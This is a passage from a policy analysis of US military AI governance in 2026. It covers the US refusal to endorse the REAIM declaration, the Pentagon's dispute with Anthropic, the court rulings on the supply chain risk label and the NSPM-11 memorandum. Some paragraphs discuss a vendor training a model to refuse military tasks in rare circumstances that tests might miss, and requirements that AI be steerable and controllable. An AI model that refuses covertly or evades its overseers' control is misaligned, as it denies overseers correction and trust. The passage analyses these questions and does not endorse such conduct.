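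Much of this depends on Palantir, an American company. Ariga compares military AI to the F-35 fighter, which allied air forces own but cannot keep combat-ready without software and data that the United States controls. She warns that allies could deploy AI that has not passed the legal reviews and risk assessments they publicly support. Each major update to Maven could create this problem, because new software can make new mistakes, leaving the brigade's risk assessment out of date. The Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days of their release. If Palantir updated the NATO version at a similar pace, an ally that had endorsed the text would have to repeat its assessment just as quickly, keep using the older version, or accept the update without the checks it had endorsed.

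## Explanations for the US refusal

The US government does not appear to have publicly explained its decision, whether through the State Department, the Pentagon or its delegation in A Coruña. The Reuters report on the summit quotes no American official. Any account of the motives must therefore be inferred from the declaration's text, the timing and what officials said about other texts.

The most relevant official remarks came in October 2025, three months before the summit. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the UN's First Committee, calls efforts to control AI through "the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive. It also offers to work with other countries and claims that the United States sets the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". So the administration still wanted credit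 for responsible use, but under standards it set itself.

### Opposition to international governance of AI

The phrase "or other global bodies" extends the objection beyond the UN, so it could cover REAIM. The administration also continued to oppose UN work on AI around the time of the summit. A week after the meeting in A Coruña, the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2 over strong American objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

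REAIM's links to the UN may also have been a reason for Washington to refuse. REAIM's founders sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI, and in Pathways to Action, the endorsing states describe REAIM as a platform to "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". An American official could see it as another route to the UN process the United States had just voted against. RSIS, however, considers the two tracks complementary and rejects the idea that the UN track explains the low number of endorsements.

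The text's voluntary status would not necessarily have reassured such an official. *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Romero and Patrick 2026), reports that the administration announced in March 2025 that it would oppose any UN resolution mentioning the Sustainable Development Goals. These goals are also voluntary, but an American official called them "soft global governance" inconsistent with American sovereignty. Romero and Patrick find the argument absurd, but it shows that the administration can object to a nonbinding text.

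The same paper contains evidence against this explanation. It describes American policy as selective rather than purely hostile, and lists new groupings that the administration created, such as Pax Silica, a coalition on semiconductors and other advanced technologies. The administration presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration also sent a delegation to A Coruña, although it had sent nobody to the G20 summit in Johannesburg or the UN climate conference in Brazil a few months earlier. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) noted in July that the United States had not rejected REAIM the way it had rejected a UN role.

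The administration may object only to international texts that other governments lead. That would explain its positions on Pax Silica and A Coruña, but not on the Political Declaration, an American text whose process it let stop. It may have disliked that declaration because Biden's officials launched it, but nobody in the administration seems to have said so.

### Objections to particular paragraphs

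Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN institute that advised the organisers, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Just Security also connects the absence of the major powers to the declaration's more detailed recommendations. Neither cites an American official, and the main evidence for the connection is that support fell as the text became more detailed.

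Several paragraphs may have been hard for the US government to accept. Paragraph 3 notes the resolution that the United States had opposed. Paragraph 18 calls for audit trails. Paragraph 24 calls for "technology cooperation" that takes account of "existing asymmetries" between countries, and a government determined to keep its lead might object to that. Paragraph 21 suggests appointing a "Chief Responsible AI Officer"; less than four weeks earlier, Hegseth had put "Responsible AI" under a heading about utopian idealism.

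The reference to human rights law in paragraph 8 is another possible reason for the US refusal. India (2025) supported the 2025 resolution on military AI as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs, and stated in its explanation of vote that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. India did not endorse Pathways to Action either, possibly for this reason. The United States, however, had accepted a reference to human rights law in the Blueprint for Action, although under a different administration.

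Pathways to Action does not mention the Sustainable Development Goals, gender or the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN agreement. These are the subjects to which the Trump administration most often objects. In the autumn of 2025, they led the United States to dissociate itself from passages in 16 draft resolutions. Those cases also show that the administration can object to a passage without objecting to the whole text, so it could presumably have endorsed Pathways to Action and published a reservation about one paragraph.

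American diplomats do care about wording in this field. In September 2026, American and Russian representatives removed provisions on ethics and oversight from a draft UN agreement on AI weapons, according to a Washington Post report relayed in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). But that draft could lead to binding rules, so its wording mattered more than the REAIM declaration's. This explanation remains a guess unless evidence emerges that the Americans asked for changes in A Coruña. It also has to account for why they refused a text whose language on human judgment was closer to the Pentagon's than the Blueprint's had been.

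### Conflict with the Pentagon's strategy

Two days before the summit, a Just Security article linked the passivity expected of the United States to the Pentagon's January strategy memo. It concluded from the memo and the National Defense Strategy that the administration had no interest in building international norms or helping others use AI responsibly. Kyle Volpi Hiebert, a Canadian risk analyst, sees the same attitude in a slogan Hegseth used in September 2025: "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality" (*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

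Endorsement would also have created practical conflicts. Pathways to Action recommends that militaries update their risk assessments as their systems change and link each system to the uses engineers have tested it for. Hegseth wanted new models within 30 days of release and had created a board that could waive testing rules. If the United States had endorsed the text, members of Congress could have asked why the board was waiving tests that American diplomats had recommended.

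Still, the Pentagon could have accepted the declaration. States need only "consider" risk assessments, and the recommendations apply "as applicable". Directive 3000.09 already required legal reviews, tests and training for autonomous weapons, and the memo left it in force.

The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. The Political Declaration process had stopped in 2025, and the United States had voted against the UN resolution two months before Hegseth signed the memo. The memo therefore cannot have started the change, though it may have settled the matter if officials were still undecided in January. The memo and the refusal more likely came from the same view of international rules. It is not known whether the Pentagon, the State Department or the White House made the decision.

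### Strained relations with European allies

The summit took place when relations within the Western alliance were strained. RSIS mentions concern "in recent weeks" that the United States might annex Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. According to Romero and Patrick, the administration threatened to seize it by force and to impose tariffs on European countries that opposed the plan. Spain, which hosted the summit, was also in dispute with Washington because it was the only NATO member to resist a new target of spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence.

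But the delegates who spoke to Reuters were explaining why "some countries" hesitated to sign joint agreements, and did not give the tension as the US government's reason. Their account better fits allies that did not sign, such as Estonia and Poland. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) also treats the American and Chinese refusals as a cause of other countries' hesitation, though it quotes no government saying so.

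The tension affected allies differently. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists Denmark, Canada, Japan and South Korea among the endorsers.

Bad relations with allies probably made it easier for the United States to refuse, because an administration that threatens its allies with tariffs will not worry much about disappointing them at a conference. But bad relations don't explain why the administration wanted to refuse. Endorsing the declaration would have been one of the easiest ways to calm the allies, and the United States had already opposed the Dutch and South Korean resolution before the January tension over Greenland.

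### Fear of restraint while rivals stay free

The table shows a simple version of the "prisoner's dilemma" that Dutch defence minister Brekelmans described. The United States and China each decide whether to limit their military AI. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to the United States, then to China. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | China limits its AI | China does not |
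|---|---|---|
| **The United States limits its AI** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The United States does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China limits its AI, the United States gets a payoff of 4 without limits and 3 with them. If China doesn't, the United States gets 2 without limits and 1 with them. The United States therefore does better without limits whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so neither country limits its AI and each gets 2, although each could have had 3 if both had accepted limits.

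The choice in A Coruña was different, because a state could endorse the text without limiting what its military does. The text is non-binding and contains no means of checking compliance. Its national security exceptions cover information sharing and states' visits to one another's facilities.

A little algebra shows what it would take for endorsement itself to be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that endorsing costs a state *c* in military freedom and brings it *b* in goodwill, and that it gains *g* if its rival endorses too. A state that endorses gets *b* − *c*, and one that refuses gets 0. Either also gets *g* if the rival endorses. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if two conditions hold:

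- *c* is greater than *b*, so that each state prefers to refuse whatever the other does;
- *g* is greater than *c* − *b*, so that both would still be better off if both endorsed.

The second condition is doubtful. If China could endorse the text and change nothing, its endorsement would be worth little to the Pentagon, so *g* would be close to zero and no bargain would have been lost. Each government would then decide whether endorsing was worthwhile regardless of what the other did.

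The fear makes more sense if the Americans expected their lawyers, Congress and press to hold them to the promise, and expected China to break it. Then *c* would be high for the United States and *g* would still be close to zero. On those assumptions the United States would be right to refuse, but the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma, because a Chinese endorsement would not help the United States.

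Many of the recommendations also benefit an army even if no other army follows them. If an army fails to test its targeting software and the software mistakes lorries for rocket launchers, the army wastes its missiles, whether or not its enemy tests its own software. Brookings, a Washington think tank, makes a similar point about an earlier restraint on AI that the American and Chinese leaders announced at a meeting, probably the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. It says each side already wanted the restraint for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

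Measures such as crisis communication do need a partner, but they may fit a "stag hunt" better, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that competition over AI resembles this game. If the 4s in the table became 2s, each country would prefer to limit its AI as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Even a non-binding declaration could then help by building trust.

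The prisoner's dilemma is a better model for decisions with large and immediate military effects. Root (2026) uses it as a starting point for analysing the race between the United States and China to build general AI in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the think tank RAND. Accepting binding limits on autonomous weapons might also be such a decision. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States looked set to oppose negotiations on those limits in November.

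The record also counts against this explanation. The United States launched the Political Declaration without China and endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul although China declined, so it had twice accepted the supposed disadvantage of restraint that China did not share. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia and has more to lose from unequal restraint than almost anyone, endorsed Pathways to Action. Brekelmans himself told Reuters that the speed at which Russia and China were moving made work on responsible use more urgent, and his government endorsed the text.

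Trump and Xi later agreed, in November 2026, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is some evidence that the Trump administration prefers promises that include China, its main rival. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work, so it hardly amounts to the verified restraint that would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

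Of the five explanations, opposition to international governance is the most convincing, if "governance" includes voluntary norms developed with other states. It is the only one with direct support in official statements, and it fits the UN vote, the end of the Political Declaration process and the refusal in A Coruña. The Pentagon's strategy and the quarrel with Europe probably removed reasons to make an exception.

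### Why China stayed out

China's delegation was led by Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. His statement, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, is in places stricter than Pathways to Action, the declaration China declined to endorse. Li wanted weapon systems to "always remain under human control", a phrase that does not appear in the declaration. He also called on countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage" and promised that China would not engage in an AI arms race. He supported a role for the UN and standards based on broad consensus. The statement does not explain why China declined to endorse the declaration.

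A Beijing Daily commentary by Jin Liang, which Geopolitechs summarises, offers reasons but is not an official position. Jin argued that "responsible use" was too vague, that the text did nothing to offset the advantage of countries that developed the technology first, and that it could entrench Western dominance. He also acknowledged that China is catching up quickly and wants room to develop its own systems. Wanting that room is probably the most candid reason, and it would apply to the United States as well.

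Jin thought both countries saw the declaration as incomplete and of limited value. They disagree, however, about where states should make rules. China voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI and attended the resulting talks in Geneva in June 2026, where it supported a new UN process, according to Just Security. The United States voted against the resolution and did not attend the talks. If the next REAIM text gave the UN a larger role, it might appeal more to China but would appeal less to the Trump administration.

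China gives up little by supporting a UN process while no rules exist. Just Security expects it to be cautious about limits on its current military advantages, and Hiebert notes that its armed forces are trying to automate nearly every aspect of warfare. The US and China may therefore behave in similar ways, but diplomats who want to win back their support would have to offer each something different.

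### The case for refusing

Nobody in the administration seems to have published a defence of this decision, but a reasonable one can be put together from what American officials said about other international texts.

The first argument is that such declarations are a distraction. In explaining its votes on nuclear disarmament in October 2025, the United States said the obstacle was the conduct of China and Russia, "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". It praised verification as a way to stop one side from cheating. Pathways to Action has no verification, and neither China nor Russia endorsed it. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (2025), on social and human rights resolutions, similarly says that the mission voted against some texts to reject a "performative exercise", without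 disputing the causes they supported.

A second argument is that endorsing the declaration would have misled allies and made other US political promises less credible if the administration did not intend to follow the recommendations on testing and risk assessment. Hegseth had just told the Pentagon to accept more risk in exchange for speed. The United States also had its own rules on autonomous weapons long before most of the endorsing states considered the subject, so its forces still had rules without the declaration.

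The argument about honesty is the better of the two, though it means admitting that the Pentagon might not follow fairly ordinary safety practices. The argument about distraction is weaker because a country loses nothing by endorsing a declaration that has no effect. American officials also can't easily dismiss such texts as empty while warning that they lead to control over American soldiers. Both claims can be true only if the United States would obey a text that its rivals would ignore. It is also strange to demand verification for crisis hotlines and exchanges of policy documents, which governments often try first because they don't yet trust each other enough for inspections.

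Some supporters of the REAIM process agreed with part of the argument. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that international talks on military AI emphasise constraints, while armed forces want to learn how to use the technology safely and effectively. But they saw REAIM as a bridge between the two and concluded that governments should continue it.

### How much the refusal matters

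A Just Security article published before the summit called the change in the US position a "paradigm shift" for REAIM, which had lost a prominent supporter and no longer had any major military power strongly engaged in it. The article predicted that a "norm cascade" would now be harder to achieve. In a norm cascade, enough influential states adopt a standard that the rest follow to avoid standing apart. The loss of US support is greater because so much of the world's AI comes from the United States.

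Horowitz and Kahn are more hopeful. They argue that the middle powers, which created REAIM, can use it for training, advice and practical rules among themselves, however much the United States and China take part. They think it would be a mistake to wait for Washington's foreign policy to settle down. RSIS agrees that the process can survive, although Pathways to Action is the first REAIM document that neither superpower endorsed. RSIS saw the choice of the next host as a test of the middle powers' will, and Kenya has since announced that it will hold the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

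Others doubt that the documents matter much, whether or not the United States endorses them. Jin argued that broad principles cannot deal with concrete dangers such as autonomous weapons or battlefield misjudgments. RSIS takes the process more seriously, but also thinks that after three documents the next summit may need to focus on implementing safeguards.

These judgments differ partly because they concern different uses of the text. A Kenyan or Dutch army can train its operators and keep records of its software without American help, so the optimists are probably right about national practice. An arrangement to stop a malfunctioning drone from starting a war between the United States and China needs both countries, and middle powers can't replace either. The effect on norms is harder to judge. Endorsements fell from 61 in Seoul to 45, but the 2026 text was also more detailed and relations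 between allies were worse, so it isn't certain that the American refusal explains the whole decline.

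## US rules on military AI after the summit, February to December 2026

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after the A Coruña summit, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude and supplies AI to the Pentagon, three days to drop its last limits on how the military could use its models. He was enforcing his January order to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The dispute raised the question of who may set limits on military AI beyond those in existing law, much as the summit had done internationally.

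### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic was generally willing to do military work. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations in detail.

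In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael also takes part in the senior review of autonomous weapons, and Hegseth had just told him to set up the Barrier Removal Board.

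Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise.

On surveillance, the company argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to piece together, and use AI to combine them into a file on each person. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not necessarily prevent that.

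Hegseth does not seem to have disputed the technical point. At the meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

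Amodei publicly refused two days later, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that some uses of AI were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do" and that others could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

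On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of wanting "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

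The Pentagon's best argument is that letting AI companies limit military uses is undemocratic. If every large AI company adopted the same limits, a few executives would in effect have set American policy on autonomous weapons, even though Directive 3000.09 allows senior officials to approve such weapons. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, objected to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

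Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander in the middle of an attack could hardly accept that. But the Pentagon could have avoided this by using other models for the two tasks, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it replace Claude.

Anthropic's argument about weapons would no longer apply once a model could do the job reliably, but its argument about surveillance would still apply. The surveillance argument is a case for new legislation, and a clause in one company's contract is a poor substitute because the government can buy from another company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the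 White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

### The "supply chain risk" label in two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

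Hegseth's announcement went further than excluding Claude from such systems. He prohibited military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have barred them from using Claude even in work unrelated to their military contracts.

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's terms of service and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally adopted the label, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

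Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The table summarises them.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the label under the 2010 law | The label under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
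| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism and misused the law | The Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear manipulation of Claude |
| Effect | Blocks the broad bans and the 2010 label | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work |
| Next step | A permanent injunction, which the judge refused to delay | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

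Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had largely abandoned its claim about sabotage. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining claim was that it could no longer trust the company, which Lin considered a reaction to public criticism. She held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had punished the company without giving it a proper chance to respond. But she wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

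The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran.

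In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

Lin's findings only partly answer Katsas's concern. Anthropic can't change a model already in service, but it trains each replacement and could train a future Claude to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version, but the tests might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. Every supplier poses the same risk, however. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court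 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This opacity is a better reason to test all models thoroughly than to exclude one.

The law professor Kevin Frazier argues that the majority misread the statute. He says it relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words indicate that the law was for other kinds of threat (Frazier (2026), *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

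Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for autonomous attacks or domestic surveillance, and neither struck down the "any lawful use" clause. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still insist on that clause and buy from companies that accept it.

### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, while both cases were still open. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25, the Biden memorandum of October 2024, along with "associated guidance". That presumably includes the companion framework, which contained most of the detailed limits.

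The new memorandum has four themes: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the first two, agencies should remove "unnecessary barriers", buy from several suppliers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". They had 120 days to revise their procurement procedures accordingly.

Under the heading of assurance, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each of these words:

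- A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- A robust system keeps working in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended conditions.
- People can shape the internal behaviour of a steerable system so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- People can monitor what a controllable system does and take corrective action when needed.

Steerability is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept the risk of "imperfect alignment" rather than move too slowly. Five months later, the president required systems to be steerable but didn't specify how steerable.

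The demand for testing is also firmer than anything in Hegseth's strategy. Agencies must carry out "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for this. They also had to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks and a training curriculum that covers the technology's limitations. An AI test range is also planned, if Congress funds it.

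Under these orders, the software that gives an officer a target list would be tested by a standard method, the officer would have learned where it tends to fail, and people could correct it if it began to list the wrong buildings. The orders would not guarantee the officer any minimum time to examine a target. The memorandum says foreign competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it sets no standard of human judgment for American forces.

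It relies instead on accountability. Commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for ensuring that AI does not censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Trump describes a chain of command that runs from voters through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. This makes clear who answers for a failure, a point that the Blueprint for Action and Pathways to Action also emphasise. But a commander can be accountable for an attack without having had enough time or information to judge it well, so accountability can't replace a rule on human judgment.

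### The limits on suppliers

The dispute with Anthropic evidently influenced the memorandum. Agencies must use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no company can stop the government from using an AI system its forces depend on, disable or degrade the system, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can make exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers.

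The text requires a repeated pattern of conduct, so a single objectionable clause would probably not be enough to require termination. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it more broadly, as a mandate to terminate any AI programme with unauthorised corporate provisions.

NSPM-11's rule on modifications could make military AI safer. Without it, if a company replaced the model behind the target list, the officer could be using a model the Pentagon had not tested. The rule requires the company to get approval first, which gives officials a chance to repeat the tests on the new model.

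The rule is less clear about a model's built-in refusals. If a company trains its model to refuse to plan certain attacks, one official could argue that the company has the power to prevent the system's use. Another could answer that the Pentagon knew about the refusals when it accepted the model. The first interpretation would discourage companies from adding safeguards even when they have good technical reasons, such as the model's known weakness in telling soldiers from civilians.

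### Beside NSM-25 and Pathways to Action

The table compares the memorandum with the one it replaced, including the companion framework, and with the summit text the United States declined to endorse.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework, 2024 | NSPM-11, 2026 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding on agencies | Binding on agencies | Voluntary |
| Uses ruled out | Nine listed uses, some with exceptions | Censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | None |
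| Nuclear weapons | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Human role | Training and oversight for high-impact uses | Accountable commanders, but no standard of judgment | Appropriate involvement; software supports human judgement |
| Risks | Agencies assess each high-impact use and weigh its benefits | A joint risk strategy to follow | States consider assessments before deployment and update them |
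| Testing | In realistic conditions, with outside evaluators where practicable | Rigorous, with standard methods to follow | Robust and linked to defined uses |
| Records | A yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Reporting rules to follow | Audit trails and incident reports |
| Public information | The number of waivers each year | None required | Voluntary sharing between states |
| Political Declaration | Military use "shall adhere" to it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

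Klare reads the June memorandum, NSPM-11, as a turn towards caution. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, disagrees, arguing that it pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The two readings use different baselines. NSPM-11 is more cautious than Hegseth's January strategy, which contained almost nothing on testing except ways to speed it up or waive it. It is looser than NSM-25 because it has a much shorter list of prohibitions and no category of high-impact uses that automatically receive extra safeguards.

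Congress's provision on nuclear weapons in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 still stands, as does the statement by Biden and Xi. But the order in NSM-25, which bound American agencies directly, is no longer in force, and nothing in the public text of NSPM-11 replaces it. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may cover nuclear weapons.

The repeal also ended the order for American agencies to follow the Political Declaration, which survived only as a political promise to other states.

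NSPM-11 gave a committee on national security systems and the budget office 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate. Some of the old safeguards, such as inventories and assessments of risky uses, could therefore return, depending on documents that officials still had to write as of June.

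NSPM-11 and Pathways to Action both cover testing, training and a clear chain of command. They differ most on record-keeping. Pathways to Action recommends audit trails and procedures for reporting incidents. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" in its list of terms but never uses the phrase again, so the drafters may have cut a passage about it or moved it to the annex.

In the memorandum's only passage on diplomacy, Trump told the intelligence agencies to study threats from foreign AI, including "AI governance and policies" that endanger national security, and told the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. He did not ask the department to promote any standards for military use of AI.

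In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon applies its own guidelines for responsible AI. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects that use AI do not always follow the guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The guidelines therefore remained in place after Hegseth's remarks about utopian idealism, at least as a standard for auditing projects.

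### The overdue update of Directive 3000.09

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has done so. The update may be late, or officials may have finished it without publishing it. Congress would probably know, since the Pentagon has to notify it of any change to the directive.

NSPM-11 specifies little about what the updated directive should contain. The update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and should be consistent with the memorandum's four themes. Trump did not tell Hegseth whether to keep the senior reviews or the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials could cite the order to eliminate unnecessary barriers to argue for faster approvals, or the demand for controllable systems to argue for stricter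 tests. The Pentagon must now review the directive every year instead of every ten years.

The fullest official comment came in June, when a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the military complies with American law and its own policies, including one that keeps a person "in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also claimed that under Directive 3000.09 an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous functions, and that responsibility rests with people, not software.

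The comment misdescribes the directive. People normally use "in the loop" for a system that waits for a human to approve each attack. The directive also allows weapons that attack without that approval, such as the loitering munition that dives on a radar no one has confirmed. If the official only meant that a person decides to launch the weapon, the statement is true of almost any weapon. If the official was describing the coming policy, the update would tighten the rules considerably, and it would be strange for the Pentagon to reveal that in passing.

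NOTUS reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had asked Hegseth in writing what he was considering and had received no reply. Gallego worried that the Pentagon would rush, and argued that taking people out of targeting decisions makes it easier to go to war. Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought any policy would be out of date within six months and that the United States had to be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 reissue, was less concerned because he expected the military to keep demanding reliable weapons.

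An update could improve several parts of the directive, including the reference to a "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose or are now choosing targets themselves. The answer could determine whether the directive requires senior review of the weapon.

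The same article points out that a weapon's design doesn't always reveal how an army uses it. According to a 2023 interview with the chief executive of Anduril, an American arms company, an operator has to confirm each target for its Altius drone, although the drone could plausibly run an entire mission alone. This confirmation is a procedure, which is easier to change than the drone's design. The current exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. If a new version relaxed this condition, commanders could switch such drones to autonomous use without the two senior reviews.

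Just Security also asks how the directive applies to AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. Such software, including the Pentagon's Agent Network, is outside the directive as long as a person makes the final choice. Extending the directive to it would probably affect more attacks than any new definition of an autonomous weapon. In the war with Iran, for example, Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is not clear from these reports whether AI contributed to that mistake, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of proposals a day is unlikely to notice that one label is out of date.

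### The defence authorization bill for 2027

Some senators wanted to put limits into law instead of waiting for the Pentagon. The Senate's version of the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, as NOTUS described it in June, contains four sets of provisions on military AI:

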